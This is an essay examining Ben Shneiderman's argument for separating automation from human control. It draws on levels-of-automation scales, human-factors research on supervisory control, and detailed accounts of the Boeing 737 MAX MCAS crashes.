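# Ben Shneiderman's critique of levels of automation and his use of the Boeing 737 MAX and automated-car crashes

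## What levels of automation are and why engineers use them

Levels of automation are scales that rank machines by how much of a task they decide and carry out, and how much they leave to a person. Engineers have applied them to undersea robots, aircraft, power plants and cars. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that these scales mislead designers because a single line from full human control to full machine autonomy implies that more automation must mean less human control. He would put the two on separate axes, and he cites the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and of automated cars as results of increasing automation while neglecting human control. The two most important scales in the dispute are a ten-level one from 1978 and the six-level one that carmakers and regulators use today.

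### The ten levels of 1978

The older scale comes from a technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation.

Divers were nearing the depths at which undersea work became too dangerous, many of the jobs differed each time, and nobody could yet build a robot to do them alone. The remaining option was to combine a person and a computer in what engineers call supervisory control, where the person sets goals, watches and intervenes while the automation does the moment-to-moment work. In one system at an MIT laboratory, an operator guided a robot arm to a nut on a bolt and pressed buttons to build a short program. The arm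 would grip the nut, make a half turn and pull. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

"Manual" and "automatic" are too coarse to describe an arrangement like that, and the Sheridan–Verplank scale supplied finer terms. The table paraphrases the later wording that Gawron reprints in *Automation in Aviation* (2019).

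| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
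| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The big change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person agrees. At level 6, the computer acts unless the person objects. Above that, the person has no say beforehand, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

### Four stages, and a worked example

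A single level of automation can't describe a task whose parts are automated to different degrees. A radar set, for example, may gather data without human help but leave every decision to its operator. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each stage, and should judge the result first by how well people perform with it. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

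Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. A collision-warning system measures the gap and the speed (stage one), calculates that impact is 2.5 seconds away (stage two) and sounds a buzzer. The driver must still choose a response and brake. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 30 metres, and stopping in the remaining 20 requires a deceleration of 20² ÷ (2 × 20), or 10 metres per second squared. That is about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. An automatic brake with the same sensors, acting at once, can use all 50 metres and needs only 4 metres per second squared, which is a firm but ordinary stop.

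Both systems fully automate the first two stages. They differ at the third and fourth, where the warning system is at level 1 and the automatic brake is at about level 7. A designer could also build a level 6 system, which would sound the buzzer and then brake unless the driver overruled it within a second. A false alarm startles the driver, but braking for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for levels and stages taken together. The degree rises as the level goes up and as automation reaches the later stages.

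### The six levels for cars

The SAE levels, the scale that most motorists have heard of, leave out both of these systems. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the scale as standard J3016, and the US road-safety regulator has adopted it. The current text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), restricts the levels to systems that perform some or all of the driving continuously. Emergency braking is momentary, so a car with no other automation is level 0.

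Driving here means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing where to go. The levels depend on how the person and the system divide these tasks and on which of them is the fallback. The fallback must take over or bring the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

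| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over on request |
| 4: High automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
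| 5: Full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance in the ordinary sense, since a human driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over. The system allows at least several seconds for this handover, which has drawn heavy criticism. Levels 4 and 5 describe driverless cars. A manufacturer may bar the occupants of such a car from taking over, and ISO and SAE International cite reducing crash risk as a reason to do so.

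The levels describe intended roles, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control manages the speed still has the role of driver. Each level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. Canellas and Haga, two critics with a background in aviation and military automation, point in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) to a clause under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured", according to what the manufacturer intended. A level 2 label is therefore no evidence that drivers actually supervise the car.

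SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the previous edition, gave four purposes for the levels: to make the driver's role clear, to settle questions of scope for laws and standards, to provide a framework for technical specifications, and to give people a stable shorthand. SAE's committee meant the document to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and never presented the levels as a measure of safety or a plan for development. The third purpose does, however, bring the levels into design work.

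The 2021 revision kept the six levels. It clarified the distinction between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). No later edition has replaced it. In September 2026, BSI, the British standards body, listed the 2021 text as current but under review. DIN, its German counterpart, says work on a successor began in August 2023.

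### What happens to the person who watches

Defenders and critics of levels of automation agree that people are bad at supervising a machine that does most of the work. The classic statement of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job.

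The first of these is to take over when something goes wrong. That takes skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. After a long spell of only watching, an expert may perform like a novice when the plant is behaving strangely and needs better handling than usual. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this.

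The other leftover task is monitoring. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

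Bainbridge proposed that a plant should shut itself down when a shutdown is cheap and simple. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so its crew need regular practice on realistic simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training.

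### The case for levels

Defenders of levels of automation think they help designers decide how much to automate. According to an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, the debate about pilots and air traffic controllers is over which level to use, rather than a binary choice between keeping them in the loop and taking them out of it.

Defenders also claim that levels have predictive value. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, which Gawron summarises, people worked at one of five levels until the automation failed. Those who had worked manually then gave the most correct answers, and those who had relied on full automation gave the fewest. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a less simple pattern. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either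 did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on. The effects evidently depend on which part of the task a designer automates, as well as how much.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, it pooled 18 studies, each of which compared different degrees of automation on one task and measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lighter workload, but they lost situation awareness and did worse once the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees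 are, the harder they fall. If the effect holds, it gives designers a reason to use less automation than would be best for routine work when a person will have to take over after a failure.

How far it holds was a central question in a 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop such scales, opened it by conceding that results from individual experiments were inconsistent, and he called for more detailed models of how people respond at each level. Kaber (2019) summarised the replies in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*. Endsley held that levels are useful but are only one of several variables that matter, such as interface design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, which appeared online ahead of the issue, argued that simplifying the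 trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others would partly answer Kaber's worry about its use in design. Missy Cummings, a specialist in human interaction with autonomous systems, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) challenged the data, noting that only four of the 18 studies had tested anyone other than students. Those four give the trade-off little support. Airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation, whereas military personnel on an unfamiliar drone-routing task did worse. The study of air traffic controllers, the only one of the four to test performance after a return to manual control, found no effect on any of six measures. Jamieson and Skraaning also reported their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full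 simulator, in which situation awareness rose with automation. They accepted that levels may predict performance on simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they were ready to drop the idea for complex workplaces.

They also had anecdotes from industry. Several airlines started with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots but gave them up, because pilots switch autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale. When a speaker at a 2014 drilling engineers' workshop asked whether anyone present was finding levels useful, nobody said yes.

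When Jamieson and Skraaning published a full account of nuclear-plant work in 2019, Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The automation guided operators through procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant failed. Automation that keeps working might well help operators handle a fault elsewhere. The measure of situation awareness covered which readings were important but not their current values. Only eight crews took part in each condition, and operators did report feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

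The objection about the valve is strong, since the disputed prediction concerns failures of the automation itself. But it only removes evidence against the effect and doesn't show that the effect exists. Wickens and colleagues admit that the original 18 studies did not test real operators in complex settings, and they say it is an open question whether the effect carries over to such work. The trade-off is therefore best supported for laboratory tasks, while the most disputed systems are aircraft flown by professionals and cars driven by the general public on real roads.

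Sheridan also joined the 2018 exchange, but gave the defenders of the levels only limited support. Canellas and Haga quote him as explaining that the levels were never intended to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also named the driving levels as an example of a scale that does not suit its context. Shneiderman worries that designers will treat the top of the scale as the goal, which on Sheridan's view is a misreading.

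## Shneiderman's argument for separating human control from automation

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single scale builds in an unnecessary trade-off between automation and human control. Some familiar products are highly automated and still leave their users in charge, so he concludes that automation and human control are separate quantities and that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

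Shneiderman himself used to place human control and automation on a single line. The slides for his Stanford talk *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compare two editions of his textbook *Designing the User Interface*. The 1986 edition has the phrase "Balancing automation & human control", which by 2016 had become "Ensuring human control while increasing automation".

### Cameras, thermostats and lifts

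A phone camera adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. The user previews the picture and chooses the framing, the zoom and the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the screen to correct it. A thermostat displays the current and chosen temperatures and holds the room at the chosen one without further attention. In a lift, a passenger presses a button, which lights up to confirm the request, and a display shows the lift's progress. The automation runs the doors and coordinates several lifts, and firefighters have a control that overrides it.

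In all three, the person chooses a result and the machine works out how to produce it. Shneiderman thinks this works when the interface is "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". Users should be able to see the machine's state, get feedback on each action and reverse their mistakes.

He also draws on earlier critics. Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues warned in 2013 that designers had "succumbed to myths of autonomy". A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board found levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive as the scientific basis for a development roadmap. The roboticist Robin Murphy, who co-wrote that report, also proposed a half-joking law that any robot will be less autonomous than planned, and that its designers will have provided too few ways for people to step in and help. This law gives the best practical reason for Shneiderman's view, because a team that expects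 full autonomy has little reason to build the good controls that users will need when the autonomy falls short.

Shneiderman's list of disasters gives his argument less support. Besides the 737 MAX and automated cars, he cites Patriot missiles that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, and "flash crashes" in which trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, he attributes them all to an "autonomy-first" approach. He gives the missiles and the flash crashes only a sentence or two each, too little to show that more human control would have prevented them.

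### The chart

The two-dimensional framework has automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one.

| Human control | Automation | What belongs there | Shneiderman's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Complex or poorly understood tasks; his usual target | Camera, lift |
| Low | High | Well-understood tasks, and those that need instant action | Airbag, pacemaker, anti-lock brakes |
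| High | Low | Activities that people want to master for themselves | Piano, bicycle, baking |
| Low | Low | Simple devices | Clock, mousetrap, land mine |

Shneiderman does not want high human control for every task. He accepts full computer control where a person has no time to act, as when an airbag must fire during a collision, provided designers test the system extensively and keep monitoring it in use. Playing the piano should stay under human control, because the purpose is to play it oneself. A task's place on the chart can also change as engineers learn to standardise its surroundings, as they did with lift shafts.

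Shneiderman describes two danger zones, excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes, which interlocks can prevent by blocking dangerous actions. For example, some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and jet engines will not go into reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

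### Pain relief in four designs

Shneiderman takes one medical problem, pain relief for patients after surgery or with severe cancer, through all four quadrants.

A morphine drip with little automation and little human control delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. A drip with more automation but no more human control varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, though none of these measures how much pain the patient feels.

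The third design gives control to the patient, who squeezes a trigger for each dose. To prevent an overdose, an interlock blocks further doses during a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and the pump limits the total dose over 1 to 4 hours. If each dose were 1 milligram, a 6-minute lockout would allow at most 10 milligrams an hour, and a 10-minute lockout would allow 6. If the total were limited to 30 milligrams in four hours, a patient with the 6-minute lockout who squeezed at every opportunity would reach the limit after about three hours.

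In the fourth design, with high automation and high control, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning set the dose to suit the patient and the disease. The device shows why it limits the medicine. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review the records to improve the next model.

The fourth design may well be the best, but it is odd to credit it with as much human control as the third. The patient has lost some say over the size of the dose, and the hospital staff have gained oversight. In return, the patient has a better chance of being comfortable without an overdose. "Human control" on Shneiderman's axis therefore seems to mean people's ability to get the result they want, and it counts the staff as well as the patient. The older scales cover only who makes a given decision.

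### The four types of control

Shneiderman later added some detail in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), which describes four types of control that designers can use.

Shneiderman replaces levels of automation with *degree of control*, which covers cases like cruise control, where automation helps drivers manage their speed. *Shared control* divides the features of a task between the person and the automation. For example, a navigation app proposes routes based on traffic, and the driver picks the scenic one.

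*Time frames of control* divide a task by how quickly a person or computer must act. Software adjusts an aircraft's engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans hour by hour, and managers plan maintenance week by week. People on Earth choose where NASA's Mars rovers go next, while the rovers steer themselves around obstacles.

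*Evolution of control* is about how the division changes as a technology matures. Automatic gearboxes performed poorly at first and took decades of refinement to become generally better than drivers at changing gear. Drivers can still take over on steep hills or ice.

He also admits that some choices are hard. A car that could not go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit would save many lives, but it would also slow a parent rushing an injured child to hospital. This is a trade-off between automation and control, and it remains even when the two are placed on separate axes.

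### Whether he reads the scales correctly

Shneiderman writes that autonomy was the central goal of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and that full automation is still the underlying message of the four-stage version. The original texts don't support this. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to combine people with computers, Parasuraman and colleagues put human performance first, and SAE's committee called its levels descriptive. His claims about how people have used the scales have better support. The Defense Science Board criticised levels as the basis for a roadmap, which implies that people were using them as one.

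Shneiderman is also only partly right that more automation on these scales always means less control. From level 1 to level 4 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the computer does more of the work of finding options, but the person still makes every decision, though a computer that narrows the options can influence the choice. The lower half of the scale therefore already allows designs that add automation without reducing the person's authority.

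His table of the SAE levels, for which he cites SAE's 2014 edition and a 2017 article by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is less reliable. It differs from the current standard in important ways. At level 2, he describes drivers as taking their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but omits their duty to watch the road. At level 3, he omits their duty to take over on request. He describes level 5 as equal to a human driver in every scenario, but the standard defines who does the driving and where, not how well.

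These errors understate how far the SAE levels account for the human role. His criticism still applies after they are corrected, because the driver's role shrinks as the levels rise.

### Objections and replies

Missy Cummings had already dismissed levels as a design tool. In a 2020 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, she also denied that the two-dimensional model was a fresh perspective. She thought the degree of collaboration should depend on how uncertain the system is and how critical the outcomes are. She pointed out that nuclear reactors are highly automated because people often can't push the control rods in fast enough.

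She has a good case on novelty. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of his later book was favorable but noted that he echoes points its field had been making for 40 years. Murphy, who broadly agreed with Shneiderman, told the Times that the model was imperfect but that she knew of nothing better.

The reactor example is a weaker objection, since Shneiderman makes an exception for control rods as well as airbags. He did not invent the exception to answer his critics, because *Human Responsibility for Autonomous Agents* (Shneiderman, 2007) already listed airbags and pacemakers as devices that need a rapid automated reaction. He also takes account of both of Cummings's variables. He assigns predictable tasks to the computer and poorly understood ones to the high-control, high-automation region, and he sorts applications by how much harm their mistakes can do. But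 neither variable is an axis of the chart. A designer has to judge how uncertain and how dangerous the task is before the chart is useful, so Cummings is right that these variables should drive the decision.

In a review of Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI*, Ron Baecker, another veteran of human-computer interaction, argues that many consequential uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, care of the elderly and autonomous weapons, will leave too little time for human control, or that people will decide there is too little. Shneiderman can reply that these systems are like airbags, which act too fast for people to intervene, and that people still control them over longer periods through testing, monitoring and redesign. That is reasonable for an airbag, which has one simple job, but a car in traffic faces the kind of complex and varied task for which he says high human control is necessary.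 If a task is both complex and too fast for people, his rule for complex tasks conflicts with his rule for fast ones.

Even when there is time to act, human control depends on someone paying attention. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, object that the framework relies heavily on supervisory control, which people do badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue similarly that the design of current AI agents hinders oversight and that prolonged use erodes the skills oversight requires. Shneiderman acknowledges that loss of skill and loss of vigilance are difficult questions, and suggests using AI to alert operators and give them feedback on their performance.

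Shneiderman's favourite examples don't help much here because they don't raise this problem. Nobody has to supervise a thermostat, because the resident notices when the temperature is wrong and turns the dial. Similarly, a photographer can usually retake a bad photograph. These products show that high automation and high control can coexist when errors are obvious, minor and reversible. Showing the same for an aircraft close to the ground requires separate evidence.

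Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also see an inherent conflict between giving people control and having automation that largely controls itself. They are surely right about one function at one moment, since a resident whose thermostat controls the boiler is not controlling it. Shneiderman's time frames are the best answer, because the resident gives up control of the boiler from minute to minute but gains control of the temperature over the day. A single score for human control doesn't show this exchange, so a designer has to specify which function and period the score refers to.

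Once the designer does that, the method looks a lot like the stage-by-stage allocation of Parasuraman and colleagues. In his 2022 article, Shneiderman goes through route choice, parking, speed control and other parts of driving one by one, and recommends a different mix of human control and automation for each. He still adds the time frames and a stronger presumption that people should be able to choose how much help they get and to override it. Both additions are useful and compatible with the older approach.

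Shneiderman calls for research to develop objective measures of control and autonomy, in effect conceding that his axes have no agreed units. Two engineers could place the same pain pump at different heights on the chart and have no way to settle the disagreement. It is also hard to say in advance where excessive automation begins, and people may call automation excessive only after a crash.

### Tools, supertools and agents

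Shneiderman has been arguing about software agents since 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software that takes the initiative for its user, while Shneiderman wanted software that users can see and operate directly. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl quote her as arguing that even with a perfect interface, she would rather have somebody else fix her car engine. *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), a programme page for the user-interface conference UIST, announced a new debate between them for 4 November 2026.

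In March 2026 Shneiderman applied his view to current AI in a keynote at a conference on information seeking. He called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" and asked for search tools that give users more control, according to the organisers, Shah and White (2026), in *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*. A week later he published his correspondence with one of the organisers, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), a post to his mailing list.

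Before the conference, Shneiderman wrote to Shah that people have goals and intentions, whereas any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the word "agent" for making computers seem like people. Shah accepted that the machines are tools, but thought this description might understate the practical stakes. Shah replied that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know and blur who is accountable for the result, because people deploy them as though they had agency. Shah thought the word "supertool" captured this difference well.

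Shah's friendly reply exposes a gap in the argument, because calling a system a tool doesn't give its user any more control over it. Shneiderman proposes adding a control panel beside the text box. He says that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. His panel would display possible goals, styles, tones and formats so that people could recognise what they want instead of remembering it. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt box, which would be a fair test of the idea.

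A panel of this kind helps most at the start of a task and when the user revises a request. Ryen White of Microsoft, the other organiser, wrote to Shneiderman after the conference that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI can take on long and complex tasks. New scales exist for such systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five levels, in which the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. User involvement falls as autonomy rises, which is the pattern Shneiderman objects to, but the scale also describes how users can exert control at each level.

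His March post doesn't mention this scale or any other, and he appears not to have answered them elsewhere. His time frames suggest he might say that someone who merely observes an agent from minute to minute could still set its budget and permissions beforehand and review a log of its actions at the end of the day.

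## What the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show about human control

Shneiderman places MCAS at the far right of his chart, where automation is high and human control is low. He writes that MCAS was flawed because it relied on one sensor, and that its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. The accident investigations support much of this account but contradict his claim about the designers' beliefs, which changes the lesson of the crashes.

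### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the engines pushed the nose further up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. According to *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023), Boeing also had a commercial reason to correct the problem in software. It wanted regulators to certify the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, which would be faster and would save airlines much of the cost of retraining pilots. The software, MCAS, made the new aircraft handle more like the old one.

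It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's position sets the aircraft's trim, the attitude it holds when nobody is pushing or pulling on the control column. Pilots adjust the trim with thumb switches. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, the elevators can't counteract it.

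MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If its one sensor gave a high enough reading, it moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about 10 seconds. Boeing originally limited each command to 0.6 degrees, but later allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

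This persistence gave MCAS much of its control authority. On the trim scale, each unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down. The Lion Air aircraft's trim was at about 6 before MCAS first activated. Two full commands would have moved it to about 1 if nobody had corrected them, and a third would have moved it to 0.

On earlier 737s, pilots can stop the motor from trimming the nose down by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back would stop runaway trim caused by the autopilot but not by MCAS, and that the pilot might not know which system was responsible.

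### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew knew nothing about MCAS, but they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and they finished the flight using the hand-turned trim wheel. They later reported several faults but did not mention the stall warning or the cutout switches.

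A different crew took off from Jakarta at 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, came on and continued for most of the flight. The left and right displays disagreed about speed and altitude. Two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS ran for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for the flaps to be extended again, which soon disabled MCAS. At 6:25 the flaps came up again, with no discussion of it on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed activating.

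For more than five minutes the captain countered the MCAS activations with the thumb switch, without saying so, while the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it out. Barshi and colleagues counted 21 activations before the captain handed over control. MCAS then ran for 8 seconds, and the first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim. Within a minute the stabiliser had gone from 5.4 units to 0.3, although the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The recording ended at 6:31:54, and everyone on board died.

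### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off.

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's, and the captain's stick shaker came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. He fully reversed the next one, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

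The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' thumb switches, because both worked through the same motor. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only with the trim wheel, which needs 18 turns for each degree, so reversing a full 2.5-degree command takes 45 turns. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. That also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down for the last time five seconds later. The crash killed everyone on board.

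The crew might have avoided this trap by using the thumb switches to restore the trim completely before cutting the power. Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (EAIB, 2022) attributed the loss of control to faulty sensor input to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). French investigators published separate comments, which Flightradar24 described as a highly unusual step.

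Secrecy about MCAS explains only part of what happened. The crew flying to Jakarta overrode it without knowing that it existed, while the Ethiopian crew had been warned about it and still could not recover. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but before the first crash they had not been prepared to recognise MCAS as a cause of one.

### What Boeing assumed about failure

Boeing considered that MCAS might fail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from September 2019, reports that Boeing's safety assessment included the case in which MCAS moved the stabiliser to its full authority without good reason. Boeing rated this hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", meaning that it was unlikely and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

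That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if it continued. FAA guidance permitted such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing checked them by having pilots respond to a moving stabiliser in a simulator, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor causing the movement. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting speed or altitude readings. When Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, it repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the same rating.

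The NTSB found that none of the crews on the two accident flights and the earlier flight to Jakarta responded as Boeing had assumed. In its 2020 *Final Committee Report*, the House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing for expecting pilots who were largely unaware of MCAS to deal with its malfunctions. The committee also disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

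The designers expected the pilot to be the backup if MCAS failed, and then did not tell the pilot about the system, so Shneiderman is wrong that they thought it could not fail. His remedy is to be less confident in automation and give people more control, but Boeing was also too confident in pilots. Its engineers could have cited the thumb switches, the cutout switches and the trim wheel to place MCAS high on the human-control axis. To see that control was actually low, they would have had to test whether a surprised crew could use those controls in time, with all the alarms going off.

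### Rival explanations

"Excessive automation" is an odd description of MCAS, which worked only when the pilots were flying by hand and automated much less than an ordinary autopilot does. But it did have too much authority over one critical control surface, the horizontal stabilizer.

In 2024, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods diagnosed the crashes more precisely, as examples of automation that is strong, silent and difficult to redirect. Researchers have studied this pattern since highly automated cockpits arrived in the 1980s. MCAS was strong because it could keep moving the stabiliser against the pilot's wishes, and silent because nothing in the cockpit identified it as the cause. It was difficult to redirect because pulling on the column did not stop it, and the cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim. Dekker and Woods overstate the problem when they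 say that pilots could not keep up with MCAS using the thumb switches, since the Lion Air captain did so for several minutes. The rest of their account fits the flights well, and designers could change each of the three properties it describes.

A simpler explanation is that Boeing should have used more than one sensor. The MAX already had two, and comparing them would have kept MCAS from activating on either flight. Dekker and Woods reply that powerful automation will sooner or later act on false information for some other reason, so people still need a good way to intervene. They are probably right about automation in general, but comparing the sensors would very likely have prevented both crashes. Some confusion would have remained, because the same faulty reading also set off the stick shaker and the conflicting displays before MCAS activated.

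Commercial pressure and weak certification help explain why Boeing made these choices. The promise of limited retraining gave it a reason to play down a new flight-control function. Curran and colleagues add that Boeing failed to tell the FAA it had increased MCAS's authority. Dekker and Woods report that a Boeing employee acting as the FAA's representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and that Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing decided this was not a safety problem and scheduled the correction for 2020.

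These explanations are compatible. Commercial pressure affected the design, a faulty sensor triggered the failure, and the failure was hard to survive because MCAS acted forcefully and without alerting the pilots.

### Whether the older scale would have exposed the danger

MCAS would rank at about level 9 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. It acted without the pilots' approval, and the only sign that it was acting was a moving trim wheel, which also moves during ordinary flight. Level 10 would be too high because the pilots could interrupt MCAS. An engineer who took the scale seriously would at least have noticed that nobody had planned to inform the pilot.

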